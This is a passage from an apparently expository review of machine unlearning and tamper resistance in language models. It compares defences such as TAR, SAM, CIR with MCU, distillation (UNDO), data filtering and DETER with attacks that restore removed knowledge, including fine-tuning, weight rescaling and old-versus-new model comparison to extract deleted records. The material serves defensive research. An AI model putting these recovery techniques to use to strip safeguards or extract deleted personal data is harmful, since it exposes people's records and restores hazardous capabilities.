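where $L_T$ is low if the model still fails on the removed text after the attack. Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ alters the result of 64 training steps would be very expensive. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift $\Delta$, so that $\text{attack}(\theta)=\theta+\Delta$, and uses the gradient at the shifted weights as if it were the gradient at $\theta$.

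The results depended heavily on the choice of $L_T$. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the removed text as improbable as possible, but the simulated attacker's loss rose sharply for a few steps and then fell back, so the attack still succeeded. They had more success training the copy to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, and this defense eventually held for all 64 steps.

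They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, each 500 steps long by default. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, averaged over these attacks, and accuracy on the MMLU subjects that the model was supposed to retain.

| WMDP subject | No defence | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | MMLU, original and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
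| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Average results make the defence look stronger than it is, since an attacker needs only one recipe that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR held up less well against some recipes unlike those in the simulation. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average, compared with about one point for RMU. The simulation can also take a lot of computing. Running one full attack per update would require 48,000 training steps, though the researchers describe a shortcut for sampling the attacks.

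### Looking for a flat region

Fine-tuning moves the weights away from their released values. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has forgotten the material, so that a small move in any direction makes little difference. If $L_f$ is a loss that is low when the model has forgotten, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_r(\theta)$$

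At each step, the program computes the gradient of $L_f$ and moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest. It computes the gradient again at that point, then returns to the starting weights and applies the second gradient there. This roughly doubles the computation for the forgetting part of each step, but the added computation is small compared with what TAR requires.

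Near a minimum, the loss rises by about half the curvature times the square of the distance the weights move. With a curvature of 100, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. With a curvature of 1, the same move raises it by only 0.005, and it takes a move of 1 to raise it by 0.5. In this example, a user has to move the weights ten times as far to undo the forgetting in the flatter region, but can still undo it by moving them far enough.

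SAM has performed poorly on its own. When Xiao and colleagues added it to gradient ascent, accuracy on the computer-security questions still returned to 57.7% after the relearning test, about the same as the original model's. When they added it to RMU, accuracy returned to 53.5%, compared with 54.6% for RMU alone. They report a larger gain for a third method, MLP Breaking, but every figure in that row also appears in the row for historical dates, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

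### Keeping out of the dominant directions

According to the geometric account, ordinary unlearning mostly changes a model's representations along a few dominant directions, and fine-tuning reverses those changes first. Two methods are designed to change the representations along other directions instead.

CIR, or collapse of irrelevant representations, filters the weight updates. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$, and $g$ is the gradient of the unlearning loss at the layer's output. An ordinary update is $-\eta\,g\,a^\top$, where $\eta$ is the step size. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, CIR first removes the dominant directions from both vectors:

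$$\Delta W=-\eta\,(P_g\,g)(P_a\,a)^\top$$

Suppose an input from the forget set is $a=(10,1)$, where the first number reflects something common to many texts, and an input from an unrelated text is $a'=(10,0.1)$. An ordinary update changes the layer's output for any input in proportion to that input's inner product with $a$. The inner product is 101 for the forget text and 100.1 for the unrelated text, so the update damages both almost equally. After filtering, $a$ becomes $(0,1)$ and the products are 1 and 0.1, so the update affects the unrelated text only a tenth as much as the forget text. The effect on the forget text also shrinks, so removal needs larger steps or more of them.

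Xiao and colleagues' own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), changes the loss. They got their best results by adding it to MLP Breaking, which works on the network's feed-forward blocks, where much factual knowledge seems to be stored. MLP Breaking trains each block's output $h$ on the forget text to be at right angles to the original output $h_o$. But the loss can reach zero when only the dominant component has changed. For example, if $h_o=(10,1)$, with the dominant direction first, then $h=(-0.1,1)$ is at right angles to it, yet the second number, which might carry the detail of a particular fact, is unchanged.

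MCU closes the loophole by subtracting the dominant part of both vectors before comparing them:

$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k,\qquad L=E\left[\max\left(0,\frac{\langle P(h),P(h_o)\rangle}{\lVert P(h_o)\rVert^2}\right)\right]$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average representation and the other $v_k$ are the directions of greatest variance. The developer finds these directions once, by running the forget set through the original model. In the example, only the second number now counts, and training must reduce it from 1 to 0.

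Xiao and colleagues then ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test, which fine-tunes the model on some of the removed facts and scores it on others. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP computer-security questions.

| Method | After removal | After the relearning test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
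| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

With MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU together, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 31.6% in the relearning test, while general knowledge stayed close to the original model's. After correcting for guessing, about a fifth of the knowledge came back, compared with nine tenths after RMU. Most of the benefit comes from CIR. MCU hardly helps without it, although it was meant to work on the basis of the geometric account alone.

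The last row, from the paper's fuller set of results, is lower still. But on the biology questions, the SAM version recovered to 31.4% and the MCU version to 26.4%, so the results don't show that SAM works better with CIR than MCU does. The three-point gap on computer security is also too small to rank the two methods, because it is based on only about 41 held-back questions.

They also chose $K$, the number of directions to subtract, using the same post-relearning scores they report. This made little difference on computer security, where every value they tried from 2 to 32 scored between 31.3% and 33.3%. On biology, $K=2$ scored 36.7%, worse than leaving MCU out. A developer would have to repeat the search for each new forget set.

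MCU also makes removal slower. On the computer-security questions, CIR alone took 96 steps to lower accuracy to about 24%, while CIR with MCU took 208. When both versions started from that accuracy, the one with MCU recovered to 32.6% and the one without it to 38.9%. MCU also reduced recovery in two other models, from 41.7% to 36.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 30.3% to 24.3% in Gemma2-9B.

These are the best figures here for a method that costs so little, and the relearning test is a hard one. But the people who designed the method also ran the tests. They did try a second attack that they considered stronger, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to imitate its internal activity. It brought accuracy to 28.7% on computer security, where the ordinary test had reached 31.6%, and to 28.0% on biology, where the ordinary test had reached 26.4%. Against MCU, then, it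 was not clearly stronger than the ordinary test. (Someone who had the original model would have no reason to repair the unlearned one.)

### Teaching a fresh network from the unlearned one

All the methods described so far start from weights that learned the material, which may be why the removal is easy to undo. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference's output probabilities in both languages until the two hardly differed. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost nearly all its Korean. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the reference did. A third model, trained from random weights on the same reference outputs, learned Korean about as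 slowly as the reference.

A developer usually has no such reference, so Lee and colleagues use an unlearned model as the teacher:

1. Unlearn the material with an ordinary method.
2. Make a student by damaging a copy of the unlearned model.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities on general text, until it does at least 95% as well as the teacher on what the model should retain.

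They call the method UNDO. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_s=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_u$ are the unlearned weights and $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 1, the student is an entirely new network. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.05 and a noise value of 0.02 combine to give 0.0212, so the student keeps 40% of the old weight and a trace of noise. The third step repairs whatever the teacher can still demonstrate. If the teacher's answers on Korean text are close to uniform, they contain almost nothing from which the student could rebuild the language.

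The main tests removed harmless skills: Korean and, in a model trained on arithmetic, multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the removed skill for 500 steps at ten learning rates and kept the attacker's best result at every stage. SAM and RepNoise lost much of their effect by the end, while the distilled models relearned far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. That comparison makes the slow relearning good evidence that the distilled models really lacked the skill.

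Distillation can't make up for poor removal. The arithmetic model initially scored 87.5% on addition and subtraction and 86.8% on multiplication and division. After RMU, it scored 62% and 6.8%; after a method that trains for even probabilities, it scored 80% and 1.3%. The student taught by the RMU model was noticeably less resistant to relearning than the student taught by the other model.

The computing UNDO needs depends on how much of the network the developer resets. At the strongest setting, it matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. For a large model, that is still close to a full training run, and the main saving is in labelling, since the developer has to identify only about 0.01% of the training data as forget set or retain set. But a company that already distils its large models into smaller, cheaper ones can apply unlearning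 to the large model before distilling it, which adds little computing.

The evidence for realistic targets is weaker. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and $\alpha=0.25$, UNDO made removal more resistant, but MMLU fell by 4.88% and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student on too little text, only 0.015% as much as in the original training data. That may be right, but they didn't test it with longer training. The clear successes come from models of at most 300 million parameters. In the language test, the removed skill made up half of the training text and was easy to tell apart from the rest, which is seldom true of a dangerous subject or a novel.

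### What outsiders found

Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. Casper and colleagues reported that the best independently confirmed resistance was only several hundred steps, and that defences able to withstand more tended to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. But each step can use many examples. Three hundred steps use 2,400 examples at 8 per step and 9,600 at 32 per step, so the gap between claimed and confirmed resistance may be smaller than it looks. Comparing two defences requires converting their results to the same unit.

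A defence may also work only under the conditions its inventors tested. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a retest of TAR and RepNoise by Qi and colleagues, in which changes as minor as a new random seed or a different prompt format overturned conclusions from the original papers.

Zloczower and colleagues tracked six defences on four models as harmful fine-tuning continued. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most severe runs on Llama-3.1, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Only a defence called VAA, applied to Zephyr, kept harmfulness low, at below 0.07 throughout, but that model's score for general ability was already 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr.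 In some other runs, the attacker also ended up with a harmful but less capable model.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and another defence, SEAM, against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The attacks raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR held up considerably better than SEAM, although in one test 29% of harmful requests succeeded against TAR before any attack.

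Both studies measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and removed knowledge could well be harder to restore than refusal is to undo. Zloczower and colleagues included a SAM-based unlearning method, but they adapted it to harmful answers in general. Neither study covers CIR, MCU or distillation. The results are therefore a strong reason to distrust short tests by a method's inventors, but only indirect evidence about the newer removal methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of gradient-based methods, concludes that none of the families it reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

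### Whether a delay is worth having

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". This is worthwhile because restoring a hardened model takes data, computing power and some skill in choosing a training recipe, and each requirement excludes people. Many who would run a ready-made script for ten minutes won't spend a week on failed attempts. Tamirisa and colleagues add that US developers have a general duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a developer who skips an available defence may have trouble showing that it met this duty.

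The best argument for hardening is that it could stop people from restoring removed material by accident. A museum that fine-tunes a model on 300 questions, in batches of 8 and with three passes through the data, takes about 113 steps. A defence that withstands several hundred steps of deliberate attack should easily withstand that, but the tests above mostly used the removed material or something close to it, so they don't measure accidental recovery directly. If hardening reduced the share of derivatives that accidentally restore a person's name from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, 10,000 derivatives would contain about 10 failures instead of 100.

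The delay may give very little protection against a deliberate attacker. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much of an obstacle the training data would be. The developer also must choose a defence before release, while the attacker can study the released file for years afterwards, with better methods each year.

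The larger difficulty is that one person can do the work for everyone else. If $N$ people try independently and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If 5,000 people try and each has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. A defence that makes success ten times rarer lowers this to 39%, and one that makes it a hundred times rarer lowers it to about 5%. Hardening should also reduce $N$, the number of people who try. But the attempts are not really independent, because people publish the recipes that work, and after one success the restored model can spread as easily as the original. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed, which people can use without knowing how to remove safeguards themselves.

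The value of hardening depends on who wants the material back. Hardly anyone will spend a day recovering a private person's old address from a language model, and hardly anyone else would want the restored copy. Most of the risk there is accidental recovery, so a method that takes little compute, such as CIR with MCU, is worth adding if the developer's own tests show that it works. Many people may want a celebrity's likeness or expert knowledge of pathogens, and once one person recovers it, the others can use the restored copy. When deciding whether to release a model from which such material was removed, the developer should assume that a restored version is already available for download.

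## Keep the material out during training

Hardening a finished model means working with weights that have already learned the material. Other methods require a decision before training starts. Developers can drop whole documents or single tokens from the training data, train the model against a subject while it learns everything else, or confine each source to neurons that they can delete later. Most of these methods are useless to someone who adapts an existing model.

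If a developer drops a document before training, nothing in the model's weights comes from that document, which later removal can't guarantee. The model is itself the retrained reference for that document, although it may have learned the same facts from other documents.

### Dropping whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and scientific papers. For the others, they first filtered documents related to hazardous biology out of the same data.

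The filter checks each document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in the training data. The rest are flagged, and a small classifier can then identify harmless ones to keep, such as a notice that tells people to cover their coughs. The strong version of the filter drops every flagged document without using the classifier, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak version uses the classifier in the final phase and drops only 4.96% there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

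O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so they left out questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, filtering lowered the score less than circuit breaking, a removal method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on the forbidden subject. General ability hardly changed, though the group's blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, reports a slight drop in MMLU with the strong filter.

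Fine-tuning separated the methods much more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Every model improved, but the filtered ones were still noticeably behind the unfiltered model at the end, while the circuit-breaking model had caught up after a small part of this training. They also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles, as a user with no harmful intent might. This undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This result is the most relevant to accidental recovery, and it is what one would expect if the filtered models had learned very little of the removed material in the first place.

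In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is too strong, since the filtered models did improve with fine-tuning. EleutherAI is more careful, claiming resistance rather than robustness, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

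The 10,000 steps are also not very many. The whole attack took 17 hours on two graphics cards, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They think data may be the scarcer resource, because WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their questions and documents. That may be true for subjects on which good texts are hard to find or judge, but not for a novel that is available at any library.

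Besides filtering, they tried adding documents full of false biology to the training data, in the hope that the model would learn the wrong facts first. This gave no convincing improvement, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them what a plausible answer looks like.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using material supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when they saw only the question, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. A search tool can supply such text automatically. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model protected against this, but fine-tuning removed the protection. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the abstract was also in the prompt.

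How far the results apply to a commercial release is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology, did not turn them into chatbots, and tested them with multiple-choice questions. The models are also weaker than others of the same size.

### Rescaling the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues examine two of these models, the unfiltered one and the strongly filtered one, and argue that the apparent resistance comes from how the weights happen to be scaled.

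For example, if a network multiplies two weights that both equal 1, the product is 1. If the weights are 4 and 0.25, the product is still 1 and the network behaves exactly as before. But adding 0.01 to the smaller weight now changes the product by 0.04 instead of 0.01. Rescaling therefore changes how fast the network learns without changing its answers, and it can't add knowledge.

They fine-tuned both models on WMDP biology questions, with and without rescaling, and scored them on those questions and on 100 others.

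| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rescaled filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the questions it was trained on and closed more than half of the gap on held-out questions. The last row is just as much of a problem for the filtering study, because an unfiltered model trained on all the material scored about as low on held-out questions as the filtered one.

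Each figure is the average of only three runs of 293 steps. The remaining gap on held-back questions is six questions out of 100, and the rescaled model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, so the experiment can't show whether the filtered model caught up. The comparison is also incomplete because Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model. An attacker would rescale whichever model they had so that it learned as fast as possible, and the unfiltered model might have pulled ahead again if it had been rescaled too.

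The experiments call for caution for two other reasons. They used plain gradient descent, and the argument about rescaling may not apply to other optimizers such as AdamW, which most people use. They also used the complete set of questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped as guessable. The ordinary filtered model's score of 45.3% is almost exactly what picking the longest answer would earn, so some of what the models learned may have been test-taking.

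Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once testers allow for scaling. Three short runs can't establish that, particularly against an attack of 10,000 steps. The runs do show that slow recovery under one training recipe is weak evidence about what a model lacks, which agrees with Rosati and colleagues' theoretical examples. O'Brien and colleagues had already written that tests like theirs can only give a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and that other kinds of tampering would probably do better. EleutherAI used its blog to invite others to look for them.

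The objection also concerns only the speed of relearning. Scaling the weights cannot restore a document that the filter dropped, so the case for filtering out a private letter still holds. The objection does weaken the case for filtering out a skill, because the only benefit there is delay.

### Dropping single tokens

When a useful page contains a few bad lines, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the page or keep those lines. Those lines can be enough for a model to learn the unwanted material. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

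In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested two ways of removing medical knowledge, chosen as a harmless stand-in, one token at a time. In loss masking, the model reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a neutral marker, so the model never reads it. A page about genetically modified crops can then stay in the training data without its lines about vaccines.

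The hard part is labelling billions of tokens. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. They labelled a sample this way and trained a much smaller classifier on it to label the remaining tokens.

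The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With token removal, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one described a type of bacteria when asked about bone cysts. Performance fell slightly on biology and did not fall on other subjects.

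The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned in training, not how long the gap lasts under fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered one. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU, compared with 3 times for loss masking and 1.5 times for document filtering. Larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training, whichever method the developer had used.

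Loss masking has a second drawback when the goal is to keep somebody's data out of the model. The model still processes the masked tokens as context for the words that follow, so the only way to stop them from influencing the weights is to remove them from the training data.

Token removal made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-removal model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

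### Training against a subject

DETER adds an active push to document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They dropped the most medical documents, a fifth of the training text, and kept the most medical quarter of what they had dropped as a forget set $D_f$. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step of gradient ascent on that set, which in simplified form is

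$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_f)$$

where $\eta$ is the current step size and $c$ is 3 or 5. Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model. Here the next 50 steps of ordinary training can repair most of the unwanted damage. It helped to keep separate running averages of past gradients for the two kinds of step. In one small model, sharing them raised the loss on biology text by 25.6 instead of 0.57 and made the model no harder to retrain.

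The main measure is how many tokens of medical papers a model must be fine-tuned on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. The table gives this number for models with about 1 billion parameters, and also shows how much higher their loss is than the unfiltered model's before any fine-tuning. In the table, RMU is applied to the filtered model.

| Method | Loss on medical questions | Loss on biology questions | Loss on general text | Fine-tuning tokens to match the unfiltered model |
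|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | −0.02 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering and RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.06 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.06 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.01 | 2.09 million |

RMU has the highest loss on medical questions, but that loss drops almost as soon as fine-tuning begins. Undoing DETER takes about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, and nearly 14 times as much as undoing RMU. DETER also harms biology performance less than either RMU or token filtering.

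In absolute terms the barrier is tiny. The model had trained on 20.6 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, and the 2.09 million tokens an attacker needs are 0.01% of that. If a medical paper runs to 7,000 tokens, the attacker needs about 300 papers instead of 14, and anyone with an internet connection could collect either number.

Glarou and Jaggi emphasize that DETER's advantage over filtering grows with model size. Undoing DETER took 3 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering at 113 million parameters, 4 times at 224 million and 13.5 times at 521 million. But larger models also train on more text, and as a share of pretraining, the fine-tuning needed to undo DETER fell from about 0.017% for the smallest model to 0.010% for the largest.

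The choice of measure also favors DETER. When Glarou and Jaggi extended the fine-tuning to 0.08% of pretraining and scored the models on medical questions, DETER only matched token filtering, though it still beat document filtering. A model probably learns the vocabulary and layout of medical papers long before it learns enough medicine to answer an exam question. That may also be why filtering seems to fail after 0.10 million tokens here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which they scored on questions, had not caught up after 305 million.

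DETER measures how hard it is to teach a model a subject through fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning data contains the medical knowledge, a model that catches up may have learned everything afresh, so the result doesn't show whether a particular patient's record survives in the weights. Plain filtering is a better way to keep such a record out, because the model never trains on it. DETER may train the model against the record, which changes the weights in a way that depends on the record's text.

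Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, tested a single subject and acknowledge that they did not try every kind of attack. Rosati and colleagues' result is a good reason to try rescaling, since rescaling can create or erase a difference in learning speed.

### Confining each source to neurons that can be deleted

Filtering requires the developer to know what to leave out. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead describes a method that trains on all the data and stores the facts particular to each source in a known place in the network.

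Their design changes only the feed-forward blocks. Each block has a shared backbone of neurons that are always active and a large pool of others, called sinks. Every source, such as a Wikipedia article, gets its own small selection from the pool. If $z$ is the list of neuron outputs in a block, the block passes on

$$W(m_s\odot z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $m_s$ is 1 for the backbone and for source $s$'s own sinks and 0 for all the other sinks. A random-number generator picks the sinks, using the source's name as its starting point, so the program can recreate the selection whenever it needs it.

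Facts separate between the backbone and the sinks during training without anyone labeling them. A fact that occurs in a single article produces the same training signal in the backbone and in that article's sinks. But every other article also updates the backbone, while few update those sinks, so the sinks learn the fact sooner, which leaves little error for the backbone to correct. The backbone learns the facts that many articles repeat.

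Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source. When they switched off an article's sinks and switched on those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the first article and kept those that other articles shared. The resulting model closely matched a reference model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed those unique to the article.

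A second model's training data included the seven Harry Potter books among 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the books' sinks off, the model continued the opening words of the first novel with a report on a city council. In a relearning test scored on held-back text, it relearned the books about as fast as a reference model not trained on them, whereas ten steps were enough to reverse NPO. The model scored no worse than a standard network on four general benchmarks.

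These tests switched the sinks off but left them in the file. That is enough for a company that hosts its model, but it removes nothing from a released model, because a downstream user who has the program and the name of the source can switch the same neurons back on without any training. Before release, the developer has to delete those neurons from the file by setting their weights to zero, a step that Ghosal and colleagues describe but did not test.

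It could be expensive when there are many sources. In the Wikipedia model each block has 8,000 sinks and each article uses 100 of them, so about 75,000 articles share any one sink. Deleting the sinks of $k$ articles removes a share of the pool equal to about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{100}{8000}\right)^k$$

One deletion removes 1.25% of the pool, which may barely affect other articles. Fifty-five deletions remove half of it, and 100 remove 72%. A developer who expects thousands of requests would need a far bigger pool or a way to delete one article without damaging others. The design looks more practical for a few large sources, such as one publisher's catalogue.

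### Where prevention fails

Filtering can't help with a deletion request that arrives after training, because the person's record is already in the weights. The developer must then retrain the model or use one of the removal methods that fine-tuning so often reverses. Sinks help only if the request matches a source that the developer defined in advance. Suppose a woman wants her old address removed and the sources are Wikipedia articles. If the address occurs in one article, deleting that article's sinks may work. If it occurs in five, the backbone has probably learned it as shared knowledge, which deleting sinks is meant to preserve. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that fit no predefined source, and whether later training, for instance to turn the model into a chatbot, would disturb the separation between sinks and backbone.

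Filters also miss some of the material they target. Suppose 0.1% of a 550-billion-token training set concerns some subject and the filter catches 99% of it. The model still reads 5.5 million tokens about the subject, more than twice what Glarou and Jaggi's largest DETER model needed to catch up in fine-tuning. Text scattered through pretraining may well teach less than the same text in concentrated form, but the amount is not negligible. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their labels 11% of the time, and when they flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensates, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering. They also cite the web's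 many languages as a difficulty, and note that a developer may discover a bad filter only after a long training run and then have to start again.

Filtering has also failed in practice. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one version was ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how, so it is difficult to say why a filter worked for one model and not another. So far, filtering has worked best for whole fields of science or engineering and poorly for narrow scientific topics. It also works poorly for preventing toxic language, which requires no special knowledge to produce.

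Finally, a model can infer some excluded material from the data the developer kept, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse. A broader filter reduces this but also removes useful material. Medicine and biology overlap so much that every method in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison made the model worse at biology. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way from carefully filtered data.

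## Deal with earlier copies and with legal duties to delete

A developer who removes material from a released model can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A popular model also has thousands of fine-tuned descendants, each consisting of the old weights $\theta_0$ plus a change $\Delta$ from fine-tuning. A descendant still contains the removed material unless the fine-tuning happened to overwrite it.

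Merging models doesn't dilute the material either. Users sometimes combine two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. If both descend from the same original, the result is

$$\tfrac12(\theta_0+\Delta_1)+\tfrac12(\theta_0+\Delta_2)=\theta_0+\tfrac12(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)$$

Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned copies of a model halves the changes each user made but keeps the original weights at full strength. If only one copy descends from the corrected version, the merged model gets half the correction, which may be too little to keep the material out.

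### Two versions reveal more than one

Releasing a corrected version can make the deleted data easier to extract from the old one. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025, originally titled *Breaking the Gold Standard*) showed that this happens even when the developer retrains without the deleted data.

They fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on a set of documents to produce the "old" versions. For the "new" versions, they fine-tuned the same starting weights on the same set with a tenth of the documents removed. The new version is therefore a retrained reference with respect to the fine-tuning data.

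The attacker has both versions and knows how each deleted passage begins. To guess how it continues, the attacker scores each possible next token by

$$\log q=\log p_{\text{new}}+w\,(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log p_{\text{new}})$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the two versions give to the token, and a $w$ above 1 exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose a deleted record begins "Alice was born in". The old version gives Paris a probability of 0.30 and Lyon 0.20, while the new one gives Paris 0.36 and Lyon 0.05. With $w=2$, the score is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, which is 0.25 for Paris and 0.80 for Lyon. The old version alone would have answered Paris, which is a common birthplace. The comparison picks Lyon because it became much less likely once Alice's record was gone.

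The table shows the share of deleted passages for which the output contained every missing word in the right order.

| Deleted documents | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU's invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU's invented authors | Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
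| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The first column of results shows that retraining worked, since the new version alone leaks almost nothing. The deleted data are in the old version. The new version helps the attacker discount what a model would answer without those data. For Llama and the news articles, the old version alone accounts for most of the leak, and comparing the two versions adds only 5 percentage points. The comparison adds most when the old version had memorized the data moderately well. When Wu and colleagues trained the old version for more passes over the data, it reproduced more of the text unaided and the comparison helped less.

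They also fine-tuned a model on invented medical records. The attacker might already know a patient's name, date of birth or date of visit. With the old version alone, the attacker recovered 14% of the deleted records in full, and with both the old and new versions, 21%. There were 1,000 records, so if the researchers again deleted a tenth, the difference is seven patients.

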